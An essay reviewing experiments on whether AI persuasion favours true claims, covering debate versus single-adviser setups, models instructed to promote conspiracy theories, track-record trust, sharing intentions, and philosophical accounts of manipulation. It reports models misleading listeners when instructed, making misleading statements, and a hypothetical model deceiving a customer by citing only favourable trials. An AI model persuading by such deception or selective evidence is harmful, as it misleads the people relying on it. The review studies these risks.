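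Part of people's larger truth advantage seems to come from having to argue against their own opinion. About half the time, human persuaders were randomly assigned the answer they had rejected when they took the questionnaire themselves. Those who had chosen the right answer but had to defend the wrong one won over only 26 percent of listeners, while those who had chosen the wrong answer but had to defend the right one won over 74 percent. People who defended the answer they had chosen succeeded 56 percent of the time when it was right and 43 percent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of these four percentages probably rests on only about 30 conversations.

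Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it mentally or socially difficult to make a compelling case for something they think is false. That explains the 26 percent but not the 74 percent, because the persuaders who did best had also rejected the answer they were defending. Perhaps people who have to defend the right answer often discover why it is right while working out what to say, which can't happen to people defending an answer they correctly rejected.

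People also gave up more often, abandoning their assigned answer in 6.4 percent of their conversations, while GPT-5 never did so in 702. If people gave up mostly when defending wrong answers, as models did in the earlier experiments, part of their truth advantage came from quitting. A persuader that never quits would then have a smaller truth advantage even if it argued no better than people.

The advantage of truth also depends on how confident listeners are, and these listeners were highly confident. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that models were about 17 points more successful with right answers than with wrong ones when listeners were 90 percent confident, but only about 1 point more successful when listeners were 50 percent confident. More skilled persuaders would therefore have almost no advantage of truth to remove among unsure listeners.

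### One adviser or two opponents

People and models differ in much more than persuasive skill, so researchers can isolate skill better by making the same model more persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1.

The questions were about science-fiction stories that the persuaders could read and the judges could not. A judge, usually another model, chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In one format, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer while the judge asked it questions. In the other, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both formats had a limit of 900 words. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, so persuaders could not pass off invented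 quotations as real.

To make a persuader more skilled, the researchers had the model write up to 32 versions of each argument, then used the one that a second model predicted the judge would find most convincing. When two debaters argued against each other, this increased the advantage of the right answer. Khan and colleagues gave 20 debaters Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, with separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive ones. The percentage problem can't explain the wider gap, because Elo ratings are a log-odds scale, on which a lead of about 174 points multiplies the odds of winning by 2.7.

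With a single adviser, by contrast, selecting for persuasion helped advisers who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already defended right answers well because developers had trained them to be helpful and honest. On this explanation, selection mostly improved their defense of wrong answers, partly by letting them explore deceptive approaches.

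Some of that decline in accuracy follows from arithmetic. If a single adviser is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is 50 percent plus half the gap between the adviser's success rates for right and wrong answers. For the persuaders in the log-odds example, accuracy falls from 61.5 percent to 51.5 percent although the truth advantage in log-odds stays the same. If the adviser always succeeds, the judge is right half the time. The result for single advisers is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the claim that skill replaces evidence. In a debate between two equally skilled opponents, only one can win, so their average success stays at 50 percent however good they become.

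An opponent may also lead each debater to put part of their skill into finding decisive passages, which more often exist for the right answer. When human judges reached the wrong answer with a single adviser, the most common reason was that they hadn't gotten the adviser to reveal important quotations. With two opposing debaters, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. An adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for, but an opponent has read the story and can quote the passage.

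The marked quotations probably mattered as much as the opponent. In a separate test with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, Khan and colleagues compared persuaders who could use only quotations, only their own prose, or both. In both formats, judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with prose alone. Prose helped the side with the wrong answer, presumably because a skilled writer can make a case with little evidence sound complete. They acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a persuader with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

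These trends may not hold for human listeners. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with two opponents, 78 percent with a single adviser and 60 percent with no help. But they saw persuaders at only one level of skill, so every result about increasing skill comes from model judges. The model judges preferred longer arguments, even worse ones, and sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

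A person talking alone with a model is like the judge with a single adviser, and usually has no software to mark which quotations are real. Extra skill at persuasion seems most likely to help the wrong side under these conditions.

### Models arguing against their own answers

Khan and colleagues' explanation depends on what their models were already inclined to say. Jones and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, since the right answer to their questions was also the answer GPT-5 would normally give. The advantage of truth might therefore be an advantage for whichever answer a model favors. If so, it would disappear or reverse on questions the model gets wrong.

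Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this idea on questions with no agreed right answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise. They asked four models each question five times, treated each model's most common answer as its position, and kept the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's position. The models then argued for and against their own positions in front of a judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

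All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the positions they already held. They also won more often with those positions when they argued alone. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for each side, it judged the ones against the model's own position to be clearer and more relevant. They also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

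Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may take more effort, as lying does for people, and so produce more elaborate arguments. The judge's inclinations could explain the conflict at least as well. Across repeated trials of the same question, the judge chose the same side between 78 and 86 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If models from different companies tend to answer moral questions similarly, the judge would often have agreed with a debater's own position before the debate began, and that position could then win even with worse arguments.

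The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models argue better for positions they hold, and it can't show whether truth gives any further advantage. Jones and colleagues' results for human persuaders are a little evidence that it does. Across all conversations where the listener disagreed, people defending the right answer succeeded about as often when they had originally got the question wrong (57 percent) as when they had got it right (55 percent). Truth seems to have helped them even when they had first chosen a different answer.

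### Stronger persuaders in 2026

Models have become much more persuasive since Khan and colleagues' experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. The models moved listeners' attitudes by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. Coaching from a tool built around the AI that had beaten them raised the debaters' effect to only 9.7 points.

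Like other studies of policy positions, this one can't measure a truth advantage, but it offers some evidence about what the models' skill consists of. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held models to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

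Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Group averages can't prove that claims cause persuasion, and errors in the automated fact-checking would make the count of accurate claims a poorer predictor even if accuracy helped a little. Still, if skill is mostly the ability to produce many relevant claims quickly, it can replace evidence when listeners don't check the claims.

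The earlier British experiments on political persuasion support the same conclusion. Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same training, perhaps because they had a better command of the facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training a system to pick the most persuasive reply made a small open model, Llama 8B, at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Small models usually have much less factual knowledge than large ones, so better knowledge of the evidence probably doesn't explain that gain.

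No study from 2026 seems to have tested whether the advantage of true claims over false ones changes from one generation of models to the next. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, but they also changed the participants and how they selected questions, so the persuasion rates aren't comparable. The transcripts show that, on the questions used in all four experiments, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer, and GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also made misleading statements more often when defending wrong answers (in 84 percent of conversations, against 66 percent for GPT-4.5). Both changes would help a newer model argue for false claims.

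Costello and colleagues' fourth study comes closest to comparing generations of models. Three of its newer models raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than GPT-4o had. But truth had shown no clear advantage when GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to lie, so there was almost no advantage for the newer models to shrink.

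## What happens after the conversation: lasting change, correction, feedback and sharing

Nearly all comparisons between true and false claims rely on ratings that people gave within minutes of the conversation. Suppose that in those ratings, a model has moved one group 12 points toward a falsehood and another 12 points toward the truth. A month later, the two shifts may no longer be equal. The false belief might fade faster than the true one, or someone might correct it. Listeners might find out that the persuader is unreliable and stop listening to it. People who come to believe a falsehood might also keep it to themselves, while people who give one up tell their friends.

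Any of these could instead favor false claims. A false belief could last longer than a true one, and a persuader with a good record could use that record to make people believe a lie.

### How long the change lasts

The best evidence on how AI persuasion fades comes from politics. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first of their British experiments again after one month, and between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. At that rate, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. In the 2024 debunking study, by contrast, the reduction in belief in conspiracy theories had barely changed two months after the conversation.

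A tie would become a win for truth within a month if true beliefs lasted as well as the effects of debunking did and false beliefs faded as quickly as the political opinions did. The 13.6-point rise after bunking in Study 1 would shrink to 5 or 6 points, against a fall of about 12 points after debunking, giving truth an advantage of 6 or 7 points. But this calculation assumes that false beliefs fade faster than true ones, which is the claim that needs proof. The political positions were neither true nor false, and the two studies also differed in country, topic and how strongly people held their opinions at the start. Britons hear arguments about immigration every week, whereas few Americans hear new arguments that the Moon landing was staged. That difference alone might explain why the political effects faded faster.

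A direct test of whether false beliefs last would follow people for weeks after a model had persuaded them. Costello and colleagues collected all their belief ratings in a single session, because they corrected the people they had misled before letting them leave. Jones and colleagues also measured beliefs only right after each conversation, which they list as a limitation. Measuring how long a harmful false belief lasts requires leaving people uncorrected, and few ethics boards would allow that for a claim about vaccines. As a result, the evidence that AI-induced beliefs last comes mainly from studies of true beliefs.

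The ethical objection is much weaker for harmless falsehoods. One of Jones and colleagues' questions asks whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth has the smoother surface, and nobody would suffer from believing the wrong answer for two weeks. Results from such questions might not carry over to conspiracy theories, though, because someone who has just started to believe in chemtrails can find websites and forums where people keep arguing for them.

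### Correcting a false belief

The researchers had to correct the beliefs they had induced, which let them measure how well the correction worked. After a bunking conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim. Afterward, participants rated the theory a third time.

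In Study 1, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after bunking, ending 5.8 points below where it started. In Study 2, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Participants had held their new beliefs for only a few minutes and had not become attached to them. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

The correction may not have fully undone the effect of the case for the theory. People in Study 1 who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. In Study 2 the gap was nearly 10 points. Part of this gap could be the continued influence effect that follows ordinary corrections. It could also arise because the correcting model was asked to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the theory as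 a whole.

Study 4 gave both groups the same kind of second conversation, which again reversed the effect of bunking, while the effect of debunking survived. This asymmetry favors truth, but it depends on the correcting model being honest. A model that looks for false claims will usually find fewer of them in a case against a conspiracy theory, so it has less to correct. The study did not test a dishonest corrector that told the debunked group the first model had lied and "rebutted" its accurate facts. Since bunking works on people who are in doubt, a false correction would probably have worked too. The asymmetry shows that an honest checker helps, but it is weaker evidence that listeners can tell an honest checker from a dishonest one.

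The conditions also strongly favored correction. Participants received it within minutes, before they had repeated the false claims to anyone or built other beliefs on them. Everyone in the bunking group received it, whereas ordinary fact-checks seldom reach the people who need them. Participants also learned that they had been deceived, which gave them a reason to doubt everything the first model had said. A person misled by a chatbot at home is not told this. Finally, participants had just confirmed in writing that they had probably seen false claims, so some may have lowered their ratings because that was clearly the expected answer.

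A persuader that avoids lying would be harder to correct by this method. In Study 3, GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when nearly all of its claims were accurate. A corrector that rebuts false statements can do little about a misleading selection of true ones unless it also supplies the facts the persuader left out.

### Whether listeners learn whom to trust

Outside experiments, people often use the same AI system for months. If they notice when it is wrong and rely on it less afterward, a system that lies will lose influence, and over many conversations truth will gain an advantage that it lacks in any single one. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test whether this happens.

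Each student in the first two experiments discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers called "an advisor". GPT-4.5 built up a record over the first four questions, arguing for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student was very unsure about. GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer to this question, which was right for half of the students and wrong for the other half. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2.

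Experiment 3 used 420 new students and randomly assigned which of them learned the correct answers. Here the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), so the assistant always argued for a false claim. The table gives the persuasion rate on the fifth question.

| | Right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
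|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure students, told the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure students, not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident students, told the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident students, not told | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who weren't shown the correct answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times as readily as one that had been right four times. The 10-point gap in the last row favors the assistant that was always wrong, but could easily be due to chance. The study's design partly explains why students followed both about equally. Both assistants agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so a student couldn't identify the bad one by counting disagreements.

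Students who learned the answers adjusted, but not enough. With two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can pick the other answer. Yet 61 percent of the unsure students in Experiment 1 followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four. They knew it was unreliable, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Only the students in Experiment 3, who were already confident of the correct answer, resisted well enough that the assistant's success was not clearly above chance.

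In these experiments, listeners mostly trusted the assistant from the start. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary until the assistant proved itself, but concluded that trust "is lost rather than gained". In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the listeners who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any track record. A good record may still add to that trust. In an exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the assistant was arguing for the truth, GPT-5's persuasion rate rose from 74 percent on the first question to 90 percent after four correct answers, but a different analysis gave a less certain result.

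Learning from an assistant's record favors truth only as long as the record predicts whether the next claim is true. When it didn't (third row of the table), 67 percent of students who had learned that the assistant was right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The same assistant with the same record persuaded 38 percent of students who never learned the answers. Feedback helped students judge the assistant's past answers, but it also made them easier to deceive on the next question. In Experiment 1, assistants with a perfect record won 96 percent of the conversations in which their fifth answer was false. Feedback would benefit a persuader who tells the truth when people can check and lies when they can't.

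There are many subjects on which people can't check whether a claim is true. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, and that a failed job application has many possible causes. Historical and political disputes may never get a decisive answer. Conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, belong in this last group for most people, because they won't get a verified answer.

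### Noticing errors without being told

Listeners could in principle identify a bad persuader on their own by noticing its errors on subjects they know. Experiment 2 found signs of this. On the first four questions, which students felt sure about, the always-wrong assistant won only 53 percent of the disagreements, while the always-right one won 83 percent. At the end, students also correctly estimated that the always-right assistant had said incorrect things less often. But this did not affect what they did on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

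Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found somewhat more learning. They paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions, some on general knowledge and some asking for short-term forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

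People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Claude raised that by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. The drop was larger than the gain, but Claude could mislead 70 people in 100 and correct only 30. In net terms, it won over about 41 percent of the people it could have corrected and 22 percent of those it could have misled. Quiz takers seem to have had some knowledge that protected them from being misled.

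Claude's persuasion rate also fell as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points above that of the human persuaders and dropped by about 1 point per question, while theirs stayed level. The rate fell by 1.6 points per question on wrong answers and by 0.45 points on right answers, though the smaller decline could be due to chance. If those slopes are accurate, Claude's truth advantage grew by about 10 points between the first question and the tenth. That growth is uncertain, because a clear decline on wrong answers and an unclear one on right answers do not establish that the declines differ. A follow-up study with DeepSeek v3 found a similar pattern.

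If listeners had tired of the models' style, which Liu and colleagues found more repetitive than people's, true arguments should have suffered as much as false ones. A better clue comes from quiz takers who held out against a wrong answer, staying at least 80 percent confident in the right one. Claude's persuasion rate was 72.6 percent before they held out and 60.5 percent afterward. If the drop only reflected the stubbornness of people who hold out, it should also have appeared with human persuaders, but their rate hardly moved (60.0 and 59.1 percent).

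These quiz takers probably learned more than Jones and colleagues' students because they already knew more. One question asked whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. Anyone who recognizes the first title can catch a persuader who argues for the second, and so learn something about the persuader. But the students got only about half of their questions right, and many of the answers they were sure of were wrong. Being paid for accuracy and having twice as many questions may also have helped the quiz takers.

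Both studies found that listeners hold errors against models more than against people. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of listeners on the last question after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one. Human persuaders convinced 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave consistently, and so rely more on its past behavior to predict its future behavior. They also suspect that human persuaders got little credit for being right because these persuaders often explained the right answer badly.

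### What people pass on

A belief spreads only if the people who hold it repeat it. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 participants write a social media post about their theory before the conversation and another one afterward. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to share each post publicly. Five models rated whether the posts argued for or against the theory, without being told which conversation each participant had been in. In a sample of posts, the models' ratings matched a human coder's on direction 87 percent of the time.

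The researchers counted the people who wrote a post in favor of the theory and rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50. After debunking, their share fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a post against the theory rose by 22.2 points.

Bunking changed what people would publish much less than debunking did. The share who would publish a post in favor of the theory rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 8.5 with Grok 4, both just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions. Among conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, debunking shifted what people would publish about three times as much as bunking did. Costello and colleagues report a ratio of 28 to 1 for the whole sample,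 mostly because of GPT-5.2's refusals.

Beliefs did not show this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 points when it argued against one, so it was, if anything, better at bunking. Yet its bunking conversations increased posts only modestly. Changes in a person's belief were only loosely related to changes in their posting, with correlations of 0.41 after bunking and 0.34 after debunking. Even among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the model's side, debunking had a larger effect on posts than bunking did.

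Costello and colleagues explain the difference by reputation. On their account, people need more confidence in a conspiracy theory to speak in favor of it than to believe it. Earlier research found that most people don't want to share inaccurate content, and that those who do lose the respect of others. Someone who now thinks a theory is 70 percent likely may still hesitate to tell their relatives, and a small doubt may be enough to stop them from publishing a post they would have published the day before.

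The measure may account for some of the gap. A fall of 23.9 points means that at least 23.9% of the debunking group would have published a post in favor of their theory at the start. Similar people in the bunking group could not add to the count, since they were already in it. The researchers' main measure combined a post's stance with the likelihood of sharing it, which avoids this all-or-nothing counting, and it showed broadly the same pattern.

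Another reason for doubt is that nobody published anything. The researchers did not want to prompt people to spread conspiracy theories, so they asked for imaginary posts and stated intentions. They cite evidence that such intentions are informative about real behavior on social media. They also argue that if participants had been trying to please them, bunking would have increased posting as well as belief. But people can be cautious in front of researchers for the same reason they are cautious in front of friends. Writing a post for a university study that claims the Moon landing was faked is more embarrassing than privately moving a slider to 75. If that embarrassment affected the results, the experiment measured how people behave before an audience that disapproves of conspiracy theories.

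Many real audiences don't disapprove. In an online group devoted to a theory, members gain respect by defending it and may lose friends by doubting it. Anonymous accounts also have little reputation to protect. If reputation explains the result, whatever view the audience respects has the advantage. Among people who follow the news, that is usually the better-supported view, but someone who had correctly concluded in 1960 that the CIA was secretly giving people LSD would also have risked their reputation by saying so.

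Even with these doubts, the sharing result is the strongest sign that argument could favor truth in practice even if it doesn't in any single conversation. Based on Claude Opus 4.6's figures for bunking, 100 bunking conversations would add about 9 people who would publish a post for the theory and remove 5 or 6 who would publish one against it. A hundred debunking conversations would remove 24 people who would post for the theory and add 22 who would post against it. The false side would therefore need roughly three times as many conversations to cancel the true side's effect on public posts.

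Costello and colleagues cautiously conclude that debunking may have an advantage where bots on both sides compete. That applies to what people say in public, but a parent who has privately come to doubt a vaccine can turn it down without posting anything.

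## Whether argument is a fair means of persuasion if it does not favor truth

A model that talks a parent out of a safe vaccine has misled her, but whether it also treated her unfairly is a separate question. Most people think it is acceptable to change someone's mind with reasons but not with threats or tricks. The belief that argument favors truth has helped justify this rule. Alexander preferred debate to violence and stirring speeches because he thought only debate favors whoever is right. If debate helps both sides about equally, its defenders need another reason to prefer it.

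Argument may be a fair means of persuasion because it tends to lead people to the truth, because it leaves the decision to the listener's own judgment, or because the persuader is sincere and accurate.

A single case can test all three. Maria correctly believes that the plant extract from the earlier example doesn't lower blood pressure, and gives it a 20 percent chance of working. Of its 20 trials, 8 were positive and 12 negative. The company that sells the extract has instructed a model to persuade customers. The model accurately describes five of the positive trials and leaves out the other fifteen trials. If Maria takes the five for a fair sample, and each one doubles the odds as before, her confidence that the extract works rises from 20 to 89 percent, and she loses a true belief without being told anything false.

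### Because it leads to the truth

In *Social Epistemology*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1999) called a social practice, such as argument, intellectually good if, on average, it increases how strongly its users believe what is true. Someone gains if their confidence in a true claim rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and loses if the claim is false. Agreement alone doesn't count, so a consensus that the Earth is flat would be no achievement. Maria's confidence in the truth fell from 0.80 to 0.11, but because the standard concerns averages, one bad conversation doesn't make argument a bad practice.

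This justification is attractive because people can accept it without first agreeing on who is right. Alexander illustrated the point on Slate Star Codex with a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. Neither can force treatment on the other, so both agree to take the medication, which cures whichever of them is deluded. Opponents could agree to argue for the same reason if argument favored truth, but if it doesn't, they are only agreeing to let the more skilled arguer win.

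Goldman also had a mathematical reason for optimism. He and Moshe Shaked proved that people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule can always expect to move closer to the truth, provided they correctly judge how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The rule applies to other people's testimony too. The earlier persuader makes a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. A listener who knows these figures and starts out 50 percent confident in a claim will rise to 75 percent after a convincing case and fall to 12.5 percent after an unconvincing one. On average, her confidence in the correct answer will be about 69 percent.

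Goldman admitted that judging these likelihoods correctly isn't easy. The proof also excludes evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If a model argues equally well for either side, its case comes close to being such evidence.

The experiments on conspiracy theories allow a rough calculation by Goldman's standard. If a model argues for and against the theories equally often, and every theory is assumed false, the average belief changes that Costello and colleagues measured imply that confidence in the truth falls by about 0.8 points per conversation in Study 1 and rises by 0.5 in Study 2. In Study 3, where the model had to use accurate arguments, it rises by 3.2 points. On this evidence, argument moves people toward the truth when a rule keeps both sides accurate, but barely does so otherwise.

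That weakens the justification but does not destroy it, because Goldman asks which of the available practices would do best. None of these experiments measured whether flattery or threats work better for true claims than for false ones, so argument could still be better than both.

A deeper problem is that judging by results permits too much. If an invented trial talked people out of false beliefs more reliably than real trials did, citing the invented one would be better by this standard. Omission would not be wrong in itself either. Goldman argued in 1992 that courts sometimes reach the truth more reliably when true but prejudicial information is withheld from them, according to *Social Epistemology*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com. By this standard, leaving out fifteen trials was wrong only because of its effect on Maria's belief.

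Goldman allowed that other values can outweigh truth. Average gains in true belief can be a reason for a society to prefer argument to other methods, but they can't explain why tricking someone into a true belief wrongs that person.

### Because it respects the listener's judgment

Philosophers usually explain that wrong by contrasting rational persuasion with manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies the contrast to models. It defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting people's biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to damage their decision-making. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adopts much the same distinction.

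El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation harms people by its process even if the outcome is good. Rational persuasion does not, though its outcome can still be harmful. For example, someone might follow good advice about a nutritious meal and serve it to a child with an allergy that nobody knew about. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who says the standard view in her field is that rational persuasion is "always permissible" because it respects people's capacity to reason.

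This justification holds even if argument doesn't favor truth. A doctor who explains the best available evidence has treated her patient fairly, even if she turns out to be wrong. It would be unfair to frighten the patient into a treatment, even the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports that most people think it is at least somewhat wrong to manipulate someone, even for their own good. So argument wouldn't be unfair just because it worked equally well for true and false claims, as long as each listener really gets to judge.

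Suppose the model invents five trials instead of selecting real ones. It describes the patients, doses and results, and Maria thinks carefully about all of it. The deception depends on her reasoning, since a listener who ignored evidence would have been harder to fool. This case doesn't fit the popular theory that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does.

Other accounts handle this case better. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit our ability to respond to reasons rather than shutting it off. Both accounts fit the experiments, in which apparent facts changed beliefs much more than sympathy or stories did. To respect a listener's judgment, a persuader therefore has to give her genuine reasons as well as get her to think, which is why El-Sayed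 and colleagues' definition includes trustworthy evidence.

The original case, with its five real trials, is harder. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence presented withstands the listener's scrutiny. Maria could look up each of the five trials and find that the model described it correctly, but this would not reveal the fifteen trials that the model did not present.

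In an early account, Robert Noggle held that manipulation makes people fall short of certain ideals, and that they fall short in attention when they concentrate too much on what matters less. Maria does this by concentrating on five trials when she should be thinking about all twenty. Moti Gorin argues that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. This fits the model, which would have described the five positive trials whatever the other fifteen had found.

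Gorin's account has the uncomfortable consequence that a model can manipulate someone into a true belief. Suppose the extract does work, with 16 of 20 trials positive, and the same model describes the same number of positive trials to a doubter. Its method is just as insensitive to the evidence, so it is manipulating her too. The same objection might apply to the debunking chatbot in the 2024 study, which had the same instructions for true theories as for false ones.

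Another test avoids this result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influencing people with honest and rational arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. We could apply this by asking whether the listener would keep her belief after learning what the persuader left out. If the extract doesn't work, Maria would drop her new belief after seeing all twenty trials. If it works, the full record would make the doubter more confident, and she could endorse her belief even if she resented the sales pitch.

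That seems a better verdict on debunking, but a defender who adopts this test can no longer claim that respect for judgment makes argument fair whatever the outcome. The two listeners were treated the same way, and their cases differ only in what is true about the extract. The report calls the line between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is hard to maintain in practice.

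### Selection that nobody can avoid

One reply is that every speaker has to choose what to say. A surgeon has to mention either the 90 percent survival rate or the 10 percent death rate first, and people are more likely to choose an operation when they hear about survival. Even an honest conversation about the extract could not cover every detail of twenty trials.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out the door. Similarly, having to leave something out doesn't excuse leaving out the negative trials in order to mislead.

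Trial lawyers select evidence on purpose, but they aren't usually accused of manipulating the jury. Jurors know whom each lawyer represents, and they hear from the other side. Maria has neither protection if she thinks she is talking with a neutral assistant. Radim Belohrad treats this kind of false appearance as the mark of manipulation, arguing that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Listeners don't reliably notice it, and those in Study 1 found the bunking model about as unbiased as the debunking one.

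Hidden intentions also make manipulation harder to measure. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked about a policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

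The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear and false claims of urgency. In the conversations about policy, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. Both versions changed minds more often than the cards did and did not differ significantly from each other. The version told to manipulate did better on some measures in finance and health.

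In Maria's case, the choice of the eight tactics matters more than the results, because it left out selective use of true facts, so the model's conversation with her could score as free of manipulation. Under Belohrad's account, both versions of Gemini would also be manipulative, because both concealed their goals. The experiment therefore can't show how persuasive a model would be if it fully respected its listeners' judgment.

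El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that an argument in technical language the listener can't follow doesn't count as rational persuasion, even if it is sound. This condition may matter more for models than for people. A similar condition might apply to speed, since the models that beat elite debaters made more claims than most listeners could weigh or check.

### Because the speaker is honest

The main reason for placing the duty on the speaker is that Maria can't know what the model left out, while whoever instructed it can find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a long-standing view that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. A model that invents a trial breaks this rule even if no one believes it, and an investigator can show this from a transcript without guessing what the listener thought.

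Study 3 showed that a duty of accuracy also helps the true side, so even someone who judges argument only by the truth it produces has reason to want such a duty.

If accuracy were the only test, however, the model that misled Maria would have done nothing wrong, since everything it asserted was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* recounts a similar trick that Kant described. A man who has no plans to travel packs a suitcase in front of someone so that she will think he is leaving. He asserts nothing, but he deceives her by showing her evidence chosen for the false impression it will give. The model misled Maria in the same way by showing her the five trials.

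A requirement to be sincere would have to cover the rest of the duty. Under Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy, persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept. A persuader who knew about all twenty trials would not accept five of them as a good reason to buy the extract, so offering those five as a reason would be insincere.

It is unclear what sincerity means for a model. Mills's manipulator knows that his reasons are bad, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can know or intend anything in that sense. Some accounts of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia apply whether or not it can. Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulative when the influencer disregards whether it reveals reasons to the target. Another account blames designers who take too little care to prevent manipulation. Both would apply to Maria's case, because the company fixed the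 conclusion without regard to the trials. The duty then falls mainly on the company, and partly on the developer whose model followed the instruction. Developers can't claim that models are unable to refuse, since GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories.

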